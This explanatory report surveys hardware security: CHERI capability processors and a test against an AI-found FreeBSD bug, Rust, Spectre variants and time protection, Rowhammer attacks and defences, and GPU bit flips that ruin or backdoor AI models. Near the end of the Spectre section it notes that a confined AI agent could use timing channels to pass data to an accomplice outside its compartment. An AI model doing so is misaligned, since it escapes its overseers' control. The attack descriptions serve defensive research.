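CHERI researchers ran a test with the same FreeBSD bug that Intel used in its shadow-stack test. The bug, CVE-2026-4747, is in the code that shares files over a network and was 17 years old, according to AISLE (2026). FreeBSD announced it on 26 March and credited Nicholas Carlini, who used Anthropic's Claude. Three days later, Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for the bug and had a working one in about eight hours, with Claude active for about half that time, according to Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026).

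CheriBSD contains the same faulty code because it is built from FreeBSD. A researcher in Cambridge's CHERI group studied the public exploits and wrote a program that performs only their first step, which overflows a buffer. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that the processor trapped on the bounds check before the overflow could corrupt memory. Nobody had patched the bug or designed a defence against it.

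But the trap happened inside the kernel, so the kernel stopped and the machine had to restart. Davis says CHERI reduced the attack from remote control of the machine to a denial of service, and lowers the bug's severity from critical to high. An attacker who can send the same request again could presumably keep the server offline. Davis suggests that compartments might let the file-sharing code fail without stopping the kernel, but calls this speculation, and the CHERI team is still researching it.

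Davis and the researcher who ran the test both work on CHERI. The bug also suited CHERI, which handles plain buffer overflows best. They ran only the first step of the exploit, but this matters less because every later step depends on the overflow. CHERI also stopped the attack earlier than Intel's shadow stack, which acts only after the overflow has changed memory, and a different exploit might have used that change in another way.

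The test is good evidence that CHERI stops this bug, but weaker evidence about how well a CHERI machine would resist a determined attacker, who would look for other kinds of bug. In a better test, outside experts and a strong AI model would spend several weeks attacking a complete CHERI system, as Calif attacked Apple's laptop.

### From the Plessey 250 to Morello

Capabilities date from a 1966 paper on computers that run several programs at once. The first commercial machine to use them was the Plessey System 250, which the military used to route messages. Cambridge also built a capability machine, the CAP computer, and Intel followed with the iAPX 432 processor. In the original scheme, a program reached memory through a table of its capabilities, so each access required an extra lookup. Edge reports that this made the Intel processor slow and limited it to niche uses.

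CHERI avoids the table by putting the limits inside the pointer. By 2020 it worked in the laboratory but had no market. Software companies didn't want to adapt their programs for chips that didn't exist, and chipmakers didn't want to make chips without customers. The British government tried to solve this with a £70 million programme, to which industry added £100 million. Under the programme, Arm released a chip called Morello in 2022. According to Shaw, Arm developed it in about a year and had to make compromises. Researchers still use it, but it was never a commercial product.

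The first chips meant for customers are much smaller. SCI Semiconductor, a British company with a co-founder from Microsoft Research, makes ICENI, a microcontroller, which is the kind of simple processor found in industrial equipment and household devices. It runs at up to 250 MHz and uses CHERIoT, a version of CHERI that Microsoft originally developed for small devices. CHERIoT protects against use-after-free and includes a small operating system built around compartments, so its designers did not have to add compartments to an old operating system like Linux.

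SCI has fallen behind its schedule for ICENI. In April 2025, *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) promised the first chips by the end of that year and high-volume production in early 2026. The first batch was on a development board in March 2026, according to *ICENI on a development board* (CHERIoT, 2026), whose author co-founded SCI. In September the company was raising money to increase production, and in November *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) described it as still developing the chips. Some customers have placed orders, but there is no clear sign yet that anyone can simply buy ICENI in quantity.

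Larger processors exist mainly as designs for sale. Codasip licenses one called the X730, which can run Linux, and in April it agreed to sell its low-end processor business to concentrate on CHERI (Cox, 2026, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*). Both companies build on RISC-V, an instruction set that any company may use. The organization behind RISC-V was writing a common CHERI standard in November 2025 (CHERIoT, 2025). Until it is finished, chipmakers risk building chips that other companies' software will not support.

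### Porting and speed

Supporters often point out how little source code has to change. When developers moved the KDE desktop to Morello, they altered 0.02% of its code. In their database work, the Munich researchers added 140 lines to Redis, which has 281,000, and 35 to SQLite, which has 404,000.

The work is harder than these figures suggest. Because CHERI changes the size of every pointer, developers have to recompile every library that a program uses. The Munich team could not port MySQL because they found no suitable version of OpenSSL, the encryption library that MySQL depends on. Guzairov and colleagues did use OpenSSL on CheriBSD, so the problem may be with the Linux tools. After several rounds of repairs, another database, DuckDB, ran only simple queries. Kernels are also difficult to port. Codasip's team got a Linux kernel running with every pointer as a capability in August 2025,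 but it still lacked many of the security features that CheriBSD already had.

Measurements of CHERI's effect on speed vary widely. Codasip, which sells the X730, says the processor is less than 5% slower with CHERI and needs less than 5% more chip area. The Munich team fully ported four databases to Morello and found that Redis ran about 5% slower and LevelDB about 53% slower, while SQLite and a graph database showed no clear difference. The team summarizes the overhead as 20 to 60%, but only LevelDB's result falls in that range.

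Much of the variation comes from pointer size. CHERI pointers have twice as many bits, so the processor's fast local memory holds half as many. Programs that constantly follow and rewrite pointers slow down the most, and memory use in the Munich tests rose by up to 66%. Programs that mostly process numbers or text hardly slow down. Morello's hurried design probably adds to the slowdown, so commercial chips may do better, but confirming that would take independent tests.

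### Why secure processors sell slowly

One reason to doubt CHERI is that it would not stop many attacks. Like any check on memory accesses, it does nothing about stolen passwords or logic errors. Memory-safety bugs can also make up far less than the usual 70% of vulnerabilities. Meignan--Masson and colleagues had a language model sort 1,448 public vulnerability records for open-source databases, and it classified only 92, or 6.4%, as memory-safety bugs. They present this as an estimate because they did not check the model's answers against a verified sample, but such a check would be unlikely to bring the figure close to 70%.

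CHERI's supporters reply that compartments limit the damage from other bugs too. Shaw cites an analysis in which memory safety or compartments could have mitigated 87% of the Linux kernel's high-severity vulnerabilities from 2022. Reaching that figure would require dividing the kernel into compartments. Shaw's team had barely begun that work, and Shaw agreed with a questioner that it would be very challenging.

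CHERI cannot protect machines already in use, because no update can add the extra bits it needs to an existing processor. Old programs can run unchanged on a CHERI processor, and the system can confine each whole program to a region of memory, but their individual pointers stay unprotected until someone recompiles the programs. A buyer who pays for a new chip therefore gets most of the benefit only after the software has been recompiled.

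Few buyers have accepted this so far. In September, SCI had orders worth just over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). SCI's chief executive, Haydn Povey, called demand overwhelming, but governments have evidently committed far more money than customers have. SCI is a core supplier for the UK's Accelerated CHERI Adoption Programme. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is also urging companies to adopt memory-safe technology because patching may not be enough. Tech.eu adds that the chip would help manufacturers meet many reporting requirements under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Such regulation could persuade manufacturers to buy the chip where its security benefits alone have not.

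### Memory-safe languages

CHERI's strongest competitor is a safer programming language, such as Rust. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each block of memory and rejects code that might use a block after its release. It also adds checks that stop a program from going past the end of an array. Rust therefore prevents most of the bugs that CHERI catches, and it works on existing processors. Google used it to reduce memory-safety bugs in Android.

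Rust's weak point is old code, because rewriting millions of lines is often too expensive. The Munich team saw no decline comparable to Android's in databases. Rust programs can also suspend the safety rules in sections marked "unsafe", and they often call libraries written in C. SCI Semiconductor (2026) argues that CHERI checks all of this code equally. Mythos Preview found a hypervisor bug in an unsafe section, which supports the argument.

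A reader of Edge's article objected that a buyer must weigh CHERI's slowdown of the whole program against the small amount of unsafe code it protects. The reader also asked why CHERI should fix software mistakes in hardware, when engineers normally fix hardware mistakes in software because software is easier to change. This seems right for a new program written almost entirely in Rust, unless the program also needs compartments. The case for CHERI is much stronger for equipment that will run old C code for decades.

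How long that case lasts may depend on AI. DARPA is funding a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. In August 2025, Shaw said that CHERI and Rust can work together, with a CHERI compiler for Rust on the way, and doubted that AI could reliably translate every kind of program. That was before the jump in AI models' coding skills that Carlini and colleagues reported. If models learn to translate old code as well as they now find bugs in it, they could remove many memory-safety bugs before CHERI processors reach most computers.

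## Speculative execution: Spectre and its successors

Memory tagging, CHERI and Rust all try to stop programs from accessing memory they should not. Spectre, an attack published in January 2018, works even on programs that contain no such errors. It exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs ahead on predictions, and which can also reveal memory tags. Chipmakers have been fixing the problem since, and researchers disclosed two more ways around the fixes in August and September 2026.

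### How a wrong guess leaks a secret

A processor can carry out an instruction much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. Programs constantly reach points where the next step depends on data that has not arrived, and a processor that waited each time would often sit idle. To avoid this, a component called the branch predictor records how earlier decisions turned out, and the processor runs ahead on the most likely path. This saves time when the prediction is right; otherwise, the processor discards the results and starts again on the correct path.

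Discarding the results removes everything the program could see directly, but it does not empty the cache, a small, fast store inside the processor that keeps copies of recently used data. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, explains that data loaded on the wrong path can stay in the cache after the processor has undone everything else. The next read of that data is faster, and an attacker can measure the difference.

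Suppose a service keeps a list of ten public numbers, with a secret digit stored further along in memory. When someone requests the number at a given position, the service checks that the position is between 1 and 10. It then reads the number there and uses it to look up one of ten entries in a table that other programs can also read.

1. The attacker sends many valid requests, so the predictor records that the check nearly always passes.
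2. The attacker then asks for the position of the secret digit. Before the check has finished, the processor predicts that it will pass, reads the digit, which is 7, and loads entry 7 of the table.
3. The check fails. The processor discards the digit and the service refuses the request.
4. The attacker times a read of each table entry. Entry 7 arrives faster than the other nine because it is already in the cache, so the digit must be 7.

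A programmer reading the service's code would find no bug, because the service checked the position and never returned the digit. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, reports that a test program read the entire memory of another program this way. The attack also worked from JavaScript, the code that web pages run in a visitor's browser, and bypassed the browser's barrier around that code.

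This example is Spectre variant 1, which relies on a yes-or-no decision. Most of the later research concerns variant 2, which relies on jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs. The predictor stores the destinations of earlier jumps, and an attacker who can plant a false one can make the kernel briefly run instructions at an address the attacker chose. The kernel's own code usually contains a few instructions that load a cache entry that depends on a secret if they run at the wrong moment.

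### What a proof about software leaves out

A mathematical proof is the strongest evidence that software is correct. The best-known example of software proved correct is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers proved that its C code meets its specification and that programs running on it cannot read each other's secrets, but the second proof has an important limit.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, and the model must include every channel through which information can travel. The developers write of the latter condition, "We know this not to be the case." The proof of confidentiality covers places where the kernel stores data, but not timing. The other proofs don't depend on this condition, which fits what Spectre can do, since it reads memory but does not change it.

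More work on the C code would not close the gap, because the specification that programmers rely on omits timing. This specification, the instruction set architecture (ISA), defines the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, so that chipmakers can make each generation faster without breaking old programs. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018) point out in *No Security Without Time Protection* that manufacturers could therefore truthfully claim that their chips worked as specified, while no operating system that relied on the specification could prevent the leaks. In *For Safety's Sake*, Heiser extends the complaint to machines such as safety controllers, where one task must not slow down another.

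### A contract that covers time

Operating systems already provide memory protection, which stops one program from accessing another's data. Ge and colleagues propose extending the ISA so that operating systems can also provide time protection, which would stop one program's activity from affecting the speed of another program that isn't supposed to receive information from it. The proposal keeps caches and predictors, because a processor without them would be far too slow.

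An operating system can do this in two ways. It can partition a component, giving each program its own part, or it can reset the component to a fixed state before another program's turn. Partitioning already works for the large caches that several processor cores share, because the operating system decides which memory each program gets and therefore which part of the cache it fills. It doesn't work for the small caches and predictors inside a core, so those need a reset. The contract has five requirements for a chip:

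- The operating system can partition or reset every shared component that keeps traces of past activity.
- If programs use a component at the same time, the operating system can partition it, and the chip does not move the boundaries by itself.
- Programs never share a component at the same time if it is organized only by the addresses they choose for themselves, and the operating system can reset it.
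- The maker documents how to partition and reset each component, and states the longest time a reset can take. Otherwise the length of the reset could itself reveal what the last program did.
- The maker states what kind of information each reset clears.

Ge and colleagues tested how close real chips came, using three Intel processors and one Arm processor from 2011 to 2015. They ran two cooperating programs, and one tried to signal to the other by changing how fast the other ran. Between turns, the operating system used every reset the makers documented. All four processors still let some signals through, and the record of recent branches leaked on every one.

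Intel's emergency microcode for Spectre worked better. Intel withdrew the first version because some machines had trouble starting, and released a replacement three months later. On the processors that supported it, the new version closed every remaining channel in the tests, so chipmakers evidently can provide working resets. But it worked only together with a flush of all the caches, since Intel offered no way to flush just the small ones. On the oldest chip, a full flush took up to 12 milliseconds. A cloud computer may switch between virtual machines 10 to 100 times a second. At 100 switches a second, each virtual machine's turn lasts only 10 milliseconds, so the flush could take longer than the turn itself. Flushing only the small data cache would take about a microsecond.

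### Eight years of repairs

The industry mostly repaired individual leaks as researchers found them. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan trace how new attacks defeated successive repairs of Spectre variant 2.

| Repair | What it does | Attacks that got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retpoline (software) | Replaces a risky jump with a return instruction that has a harmless prediction | Retbleed |
| jmp2ret (software, AMD) | Sends all kernel returns through one place and cleans its entry in the predictor | Inception |
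| saferet (software, AMD) | Adds a harmless prediction just before each return | TONTOU |
| Enhanced IBRS (hardware, Intel) | Keeps the predictions of ordinary programs away from the kernel | Branch History Injection, Branch Privilege Injection |
| Clearing or isolating the branch history (software on older Intel chips, hardware on newer ones) | Stops ordinary programs from steering the kernel through the record of recent branches | Training Solo, TONTOU |

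New processors have not ended this sequence of attacks. Branch Privilege Injection, from 2025, got past Enhanced IBRS because Intel's predictors update with a delay, so an ordinary program could still train predictions for the kernel. Training Solo, from the same year, worked even on Intel's newest chips, which isolate the branch history automatically. The attacker makes one part of the kernel train the predictor for another, so even perfect isolation between programs and the kernel would not prevent the attack. In response, Intel advised clearing the branch history at more points and introduced a new instruction that acts as a barrier.

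TONTOU, which became public in August 2026, exploits the short gap that most of these repairs leave between cleaning or isolating the predictor and the kernel's use of it. Trujillo and Yan, both at MIT, used a timer to interrupt the kernel during that gap. The kernel's interrupt-handling code then put misleading entries back into the predictor. With saferet, the gap is two instructions long and normally lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*.

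Trujillo and Yan tested Intel's Cascade Lake Refresh and Arrow Lake processors and AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 4 with current mitigations switched on. Wrong predictions occurred in the kernel on chips from both makers, but they built a complete attack only for Zen 2. The attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. It also found the kernel's randomized location in all ten attempts, usually in about nine minutes, and located the file containing the administrator's hashed password in five of ten.

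Branch Target Reuse followed in September, from researchers in Amsterdam and Pisa. It targets just-in-time compilers, which browsers and the Linux kernel use to create machine code while a program runs. When the compiler replaces a piece of code, the predictor may still hold a destination inside the old code. The processor can then start in the middle of a new instruction and read its bytes as a different one. Spider's Web's *Nowa metoda ataku na procesory. Wykorzystuje funkcję, która miała przyspieszać komputer* (2026) compares this to use-after-free, since the stored destination outlives the code it belonged to.

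This attack is roughly a thousand times faster than TONTOU. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives speeds of 5.7 kilobytes per second on Intel's Raptor Cove cores and 5.4 on the newer Lion Cove, fast enough to extract an administrator's scrambled password. The demonstrations ran on Linux with Intel processors, but *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists AMD and Arm chips as exposed too.

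### Who repaired what, and at what cost

Trujillo and Yan reported TONTOU to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026. AMD chose to fix it with a Linux kernel patch, which Digital Trends says has been released. Owners can therefore install the fix without buying a new chip.

Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a reward, but plans no new fix. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026), a notice dated 10 August, describes the attack as related to scenarios that the company's existing guidance covers. Trujillo and Yan disagree, because that guidance doesn't mention interrupts and Linux's default settings don't stop the attack. They add that older Intel chips are hard to fix. Clearing the branch history again after each interrupt would leave it in the same state every time, which would probably make the wrong predictions easier to trigger. Newer chips have the barrier instruction, which should work,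 according to its description.

Arm told the researchers that it does not actively protect against this type of leak. It later said that its existing guidance deals with the risks, according to The Hacker News (2026). So one maker released a patch in response to the report, and the other two did not. Users can't easily judge who is right, because that depends on whether someone can build a full attack on the other chips.

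A more thorough fix, available on many processors, is for the kernel to reset the branch predictor completely every time a program calls the kernel. Trujillo and Yan say this could replace saferet but would greatly reduce performance, and TechRadar makes a similar point about Branch Target Reuse. The predictor starts from nothing after each reset, and ordinary programs call the kernel far more often than a cloud computer switches between virtual machines.

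Ge and colleagues cite a measured average slowdown of 7% from dividing the largest cache into fixed parts. They say this is far less than the slowdown from the defences in use in 2018 against Spectre and Meltdown, a related attack from the same year, but they give no figure for those defences.

### Processors built for time protection

Two experiments suggest that time protection itself can work without slowing programs much. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) added a reset instruction to CVA6, a simple open-source processor that runs instructions in order. Programs ran about 2% slower.

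Fast processors are harder to reset because they reorder instructions and keep essential data mixed with traces of past activity. For example, a table inside the processor records where the program's current values are. The table affects timing, so it needs clearing, but clearing it would lose the values. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini solved this in *fence.t.s* (2024) on OpenC910, an industrial processor that reorders instructions. The operating system copies the values to memory, clears the caches, predictors and internal storage, and then puts the values back. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, so the length of the reset reveals nothing.

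OpenC910 needed only one new instruction, with no notable increase in chip area. The caches and the branch predictor leaked clearly before the change, and afterwards any remaining signal was too weak to distinguish from noise. The average slowdown was 1.0%, but this figure assumes 100 switches a second and would not hold for a reset at every call to the kernel. The test also used one core on a reprogrammable chip at 50 MHz, a very different setup from a server with dozens of cores. Ge and colleagues had already warned that the connections between cores are a harder problem, because current hardware offers no way to divide those connections.

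These are measurements, and a test can miss a channel that nobody thought to look for. A proof would need a leakage contract, which states precisely what a processor's timing may reveal, and a check of the whole chip design against that contract. The seL4 team is working on the software half. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison describes unfinished proofs that the kernel enforces time protection if the hardware meets its side of the contract. A research platform based on CVA6 now has the features that the proofs require, but mainstream chips still lack some of them. Proper reset instructions make the proof feasible, because software substitutes work only if one knows exactly how each cache decides what to replace.

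Large commercial processors are much further from such a proof. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) says researchers still lack a precise understanding of how current processors speculate. Some leaks appear only when two kinds of prediction interact, so checking each kind separately will miss them. New attacks also keep revealing kinds of prediction that outsiders did not know about. An outsider can check a program against a model of an Intel processor, but if the model leaves out a predictor, the check may miss leaks on the real chip. The open designs are therefore a better place to start, even though few people own computers that use them.

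### Whether rarity is reassuring

Criminals seem to have little use for Spectre, which is a reasonable objection to all this effort. Intel says it has not observed a real-world, end-to-end TONTOU attack on its processors, and Digital Trends doubts that ordinary malware could use the method on a random PC. An attacker must already be running code on the machine, and can then often find an ordinary software bug that gives full control, though using stolen passwords is even easier.

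Intel's statement is limited evidence because it covers one new attack and comes from the company that decided not to fix it. Victims might also fail to notice a speculative leak, since the processor discards the forbidden work and a read can succeed without crashing a program or leaving a log entry. These attacks are probably rare, but the public record can't show how rare.

The speed of the leak limits what is worth stealing. At TONTOU's rate, reading a 32-byte encryption key takes about six seconds once the attacker knows where it is, or perhaps a minute with repeated reads to correct errors. A terabyte of model weights would take more than five years even at the speed of Branch Target Reuse. Spectre is therefore better suited to stealing a key that decrypts an AI model than to copying the model directly.

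The rarity of speculative execution attacks would be less reassuring if other defences improved. If memory tagging and CHERI remove the easy bugs, attackers will have more reason to turn to speculative leaks. These leaks can also weaken the defences, as they did with memory tagging on Pixel phones.

It would also matter if the attacks became easier to build. Trujillo and Yan had to try many system calls, search the kernel for usable instructions and adjust the timing until about 2% of attempts hit the gap under the right conditions. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could keep doing this kind of slow, repetitive work. Many Spectre repairs may therefore be mitigations that mainly make an attack tedious. *CCX* (2026), a paper on shielding programs from the rest of an Arm computer, warns that most modern hardware countermeasures to side channels have proved insufficient over time.

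The objection is already weaker for a cloud company, because it rents its machines to strangers who run their own code. An AI agent with permission to run programs has the same access. It may not need to trick the processor into a wrong prediction. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, both programs were built to cooperate, and a confined AI could use the same timing signals to pass data to an accomplice outside its compartment.

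## Rowhammer: memory chips that corrupt their neighbours

Rowhammer, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel described in 2014, lets an attacker change memory, whereas Spectre only lets an attacker read it. If a program reads one part of a memory chip many thousands of times in a fraction of a second, bits in a neighbouring part can flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, even though the program isn't allowed to access them. Each read is valid, so a tag check or a CHERI bounds check would allow it. The seL4 proofs do not help either, because they assume that the hardware behaves as modelled.

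### How one row disturbs another

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away quickly, so the memory controller, the circuit that manages traffic between processor and memory, has to keep refreshing it. In DDR5, the current generation of memory, the controller refreshes every bit at least once every 32 milliseconds.

The cells are arranged in rows of a thousand bytes or more. To read a single value, the chip must activate the whole row, and each activation makes the charge in nearby rows leak a little faster. If a program activates the same row often enough before the next refresh, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value from it.

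Chipmakers knew of this effect before 2014 and treated it as a reliability problem, according to Kaspersky's *Phoenix*. It became useful to attackers as cells shrank and moved closer together. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from about 140,000 in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020. This overstates the drop by about a factor of two, because the 2020 figure counts activations per side in an attack on a row from both sides. Thresholds for DDR5 have since stayed between 5,000 and 12,000, and the industry doesn't expect them to fall below a few thousand. These thresholds are still far below the number of activations an attacker can make in one section of a DDR5 chip between refreshes, which is up to 620,000.

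A flipped bit is most useful to an attacker in a page table, the operating system's record of which memory each program may use. Page tables are stored in the same DRAM as other data. If a flip changes an address in one, a program can gain access to the kernel's memory even if the kernel's code has no bugs.

### Early repairs

Error-correcting memory was already available when Rowhammer became public. It stores a few extra bits with each word of data, usually enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. This handles occasional random faults well, but an attacker can flip several bits in the same word, and the correction may then miss the error or produce another wrong value. An attack called ECCploit got past this protection. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says that these codes can't reliably detect such errors because engineers didn't design them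 for security. It adds that encrypting memory doesn't help unless the encryption also detects changes.

The industry's own remedy was target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time, and an attack called TRRespass overwhelmed the tracker by hammering many rows at once. Blacksmith, from 2021, used irregular patterns to avoid the moments when the chip was sampling.

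Manufacturers gave DDR5 more elaborate versions of target row refresh and kept the designs secret. Kaspersky writes that many people therefore believed DDR5 had effectively solved the problem. In 2024 an attack called ZenHammer flipped bits in DDR5 too, though only under certain conditions. AMD, whose processors the researchers had used, recommended error correction and faster refresh. It also told customers to ask the manufacturer of their memory or computer whether the product was vulnerable, but customers had no practical way to check the answer.

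### Phoenix

Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google worked out how the secret protection in DDR5 behaves (*Phoenix*, 2026). They published the attack in September 2025. They tested 15 modules from SK Hynix, one of the largest memory makers, on a computer with an AMD Zen 4 processor. The affected chips date from 2021 to 2024, according to Notebookcheck.

The protection had far fewer weak moments than earlier versions, and they were spread over a long cycle. The cycle lasted 128 refresh intervals on some modules and 2,608, or about 10 milliseconds, on others. An attack has to stay synchronized with the chip's refreshes throughout the cycle, and earlier methods lost synchronization. Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing.

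| Result | Modules, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Bit flips | 15 |
| Reading and writing arbitrary memory through page tables | 15 |
| Attack on an RSA-2048 login key | 11 |
| Altering sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights | 5 |

According to Kaspersky, gaining access to arbitrary memory takes about five seconds to seven minutes, depending on the module. On a computer with default settings, the team took full control in as little as 109 seconds. The error correction built into DDR5 chips did not stop the attack, according to a statement from the ETH group quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025).

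Fifteen out of fifteen is strong evidence about one manufacturer's modules but little evidence about the others. SecurityWeek reports that nobody should assume other makers' modules are safe. Kaspersky calls the weakness fairly simple and expects SK Hynix to fix it easily, but the fix would help only future modules because the protection is built into the chip.

Owners of existing modules can refresh them more often. Tripling the refresh rate cuts the time an attacker has between refreshes to a third, and in the team's tests this stopped Phoenix. It also slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by 8.4%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*.

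AMD has since chosen another refresh scheme, Mixed Refresh Mode, which computer owners receive as a firmware update. In late October, 13 months after Phoenix became public, Antipov (2026) reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that new firmware for some desktop boards turns the mode on by default. The 8.4% figure doesn't apply to the new mode, and no one has published measurements of how much it slows a computer. Some owners who had tuned their memory by hand may see crashes. They can go back to the old mode, but they lose the protection if they do.

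Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack in a real incident, so switching the protection off to stop crashes may be reasonable on a home PC. It would be a poor choice on a cloud server or a machine that runs AI agents, because an attacker can launch Phoenix, like Spectre, from any program they are allowed to run.

### Counting every activation

Marazzi and colleagues conclude that future memory needs a more principled defence, such as per-row activation counting. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, has already added this to the DDR5 specification as an option. *PRACtical* (2025), a paper on making the scheme faster, traces it to an earlier research design called Panopticon.

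Each row gets a few extra cells that hold a counter, and the chip adds one to it every time the row is activated. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which pauses other traffic while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. Attackers can't overload the tracker or hide activations between samples, because every row has its own counter and the chip counts every activation. Unlike target row refresh, which was safe only while attackers didn't understand it, per-row counting should stay safe even if they know every detail, as long as the limit is low enough.

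Setting that limit is hard because the physics is not fully understood. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) finds that existing physical models don't explain all the flips researchers observe, and offers new simulations that match them better. In *DeJaVu* (2026), tests on 112 older DDR4 chips from all three major manufacturers showed that a row's threshold depends partly on what it stored before. Overwriting that data with its opposite made the row's bits easier to flip. Designers can allow for this with a safety margin, but in one example a 20% margin slowed the system by 6.3%.

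Counting can also miss a related effect called RowPress, in which a program keeps a row open for a long time instead of opening it repeatedly. Taneja and Qureshi say the memory controller can deal with this by closing rows promptly.

Updating the counter also slows memory down, because it lengthens the step that closes a row from 15 to 36 nanoseconds, according to *PRACtical*. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking. The match with the figure for tripled refresh is a coincidence. *CnC-PRAC* (2025) gives a slowdown of up to 10% and describes an alternative that keeps the counters in a separate part of the chip, which is faster but can use over 10% more energy.

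Alerts slow the machine further. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the controller answers each alert with one, two or four commands, and each command stalls a whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds. A hostile program could presumably trigger alerts to slow down other programs. Those programs could also measure the delay, so the Rowhammer fix might open a timing channel like the ones Ge and colleagues wanted to close.

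Buyers can't yet get this protection. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, whose attack on graphics cards is described below, knew of no commercial system that had it in July 2025. Google says that current DDR5 systems lack it, and that later versions of DDR5 will have it, as will LPDDR6, the next memory for phones and laptops. It gives no date. Old modules will remain in use even after protected ones arrive. Large cloud companies have begun reusing memory from retired servers in new ones, and Taneja and Qureshi expect today's vulnerable DDR5 modules to last more than another decade.

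### Protecting old modules from the processor

A memory controller can protect old modules because it is part of the processor, which cloud companies replace anyway. Microsoft has built such a defence, called Sigries, into its Azure Cobalt 200 server chip. It keeps a small table for each section of memory to track the rows activated most often. Ordinary programs never fill the table, so they don't slow down. If a program overflows it, the controller switches to picking activations at random and refreshing the neighbours of the activated rows.

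Triggering refreshes at random can be very safe if designers set the probability high enough. Taneja and Qureshi assume a threshold of 3,000 activations on each side of a row, and a 1/150 chance that each activation triggers a refresh. To flip a bit, an attacker needs 6,000 activations without a refresh. The probability of that is (149/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

But Taneja and Qureshi argue that Sigries loses this safety when it switches between its two methods. When the controller returns to the table, it starts counting from zero, even though a row may already have been activated hundreds of times since its last refresh. Microsoft's design also allows up to an hour of weaker protection per year in each section, and an attacker can exploit all of those periods by moving from one section to the next. They calculate that such an attack would succeed in about one second on average, compared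 with 13 years if the controller used random refresh all the time.

Sigries's critics did not attack a real server. They had to estimate Microsoft's settings, which are unpublished, and they are proposing a competing design. Their criticism still shows the value of publication. Sigries is the first Rowhammer defence in commercial use that a research paper describes in detail, so outsiders could examine its logic without first spending months reverse-engineering a chip.

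### A single flipped bit in an AI model

AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000. They found only eight bits they could flip, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

A model's weights are often stored as 16-bit numbers. Five of the bits hold an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten hold its digits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. The error then affects every later step of the calculation.

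The Toronto researchers tested five models that sort pictures into a thousand categories. One of them, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08%, slightly worse than guessing at random. The other four did just as badly. Flips among the digits had almost no effect. The accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, each hitting a different weight, but eight attempts were enough on average to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99%.

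The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same card, error correction to be off, and the software managing the card's memory to reuse freed blocks predictably. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, including the A100, which is built for data centres.

A backdoor is harder for an operator to spot than a fault that makes a model get everything wrong, because the model behaves normally until it receives an input with a hidden trigger. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) used Rowhammer to plant backdoors by first recording which bits a particular memory chip tends to flip, then arranging the model's weights in memory to suit them. On three DDR4 chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, while accuracy on normal pictures stayed above 83%. The models were small image classifiers, so it is not clear how well this would work on a large language model.

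### From the graphics card to the whole machine

In April 2026 researchers disclosed three attacks that used bit flips in GPU memory to alter the card's page tables. The most serious, GPUBreach, then took over the host computer through memory-safety bugs in Nvidia's driver (The Hacker News, 2026). It worked even with an enabled IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, GeForge needed the IOMMU off, and GDDRHammer never gained full control. The IOMMU could therefore block GeForge, but it couldn't make up for bugs in the driver.

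GPUBreach also affected AI models directly. By altering one instruction in a library that many models use for their arithmetic, the researchers cut accuracy from 80% to 0% without changing the weights. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* adds that they read weights from a language model. Google paid them a $600 reward. Heise takes this as a sign that Google doesn't consider the danger great, since a serious flaw in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000.

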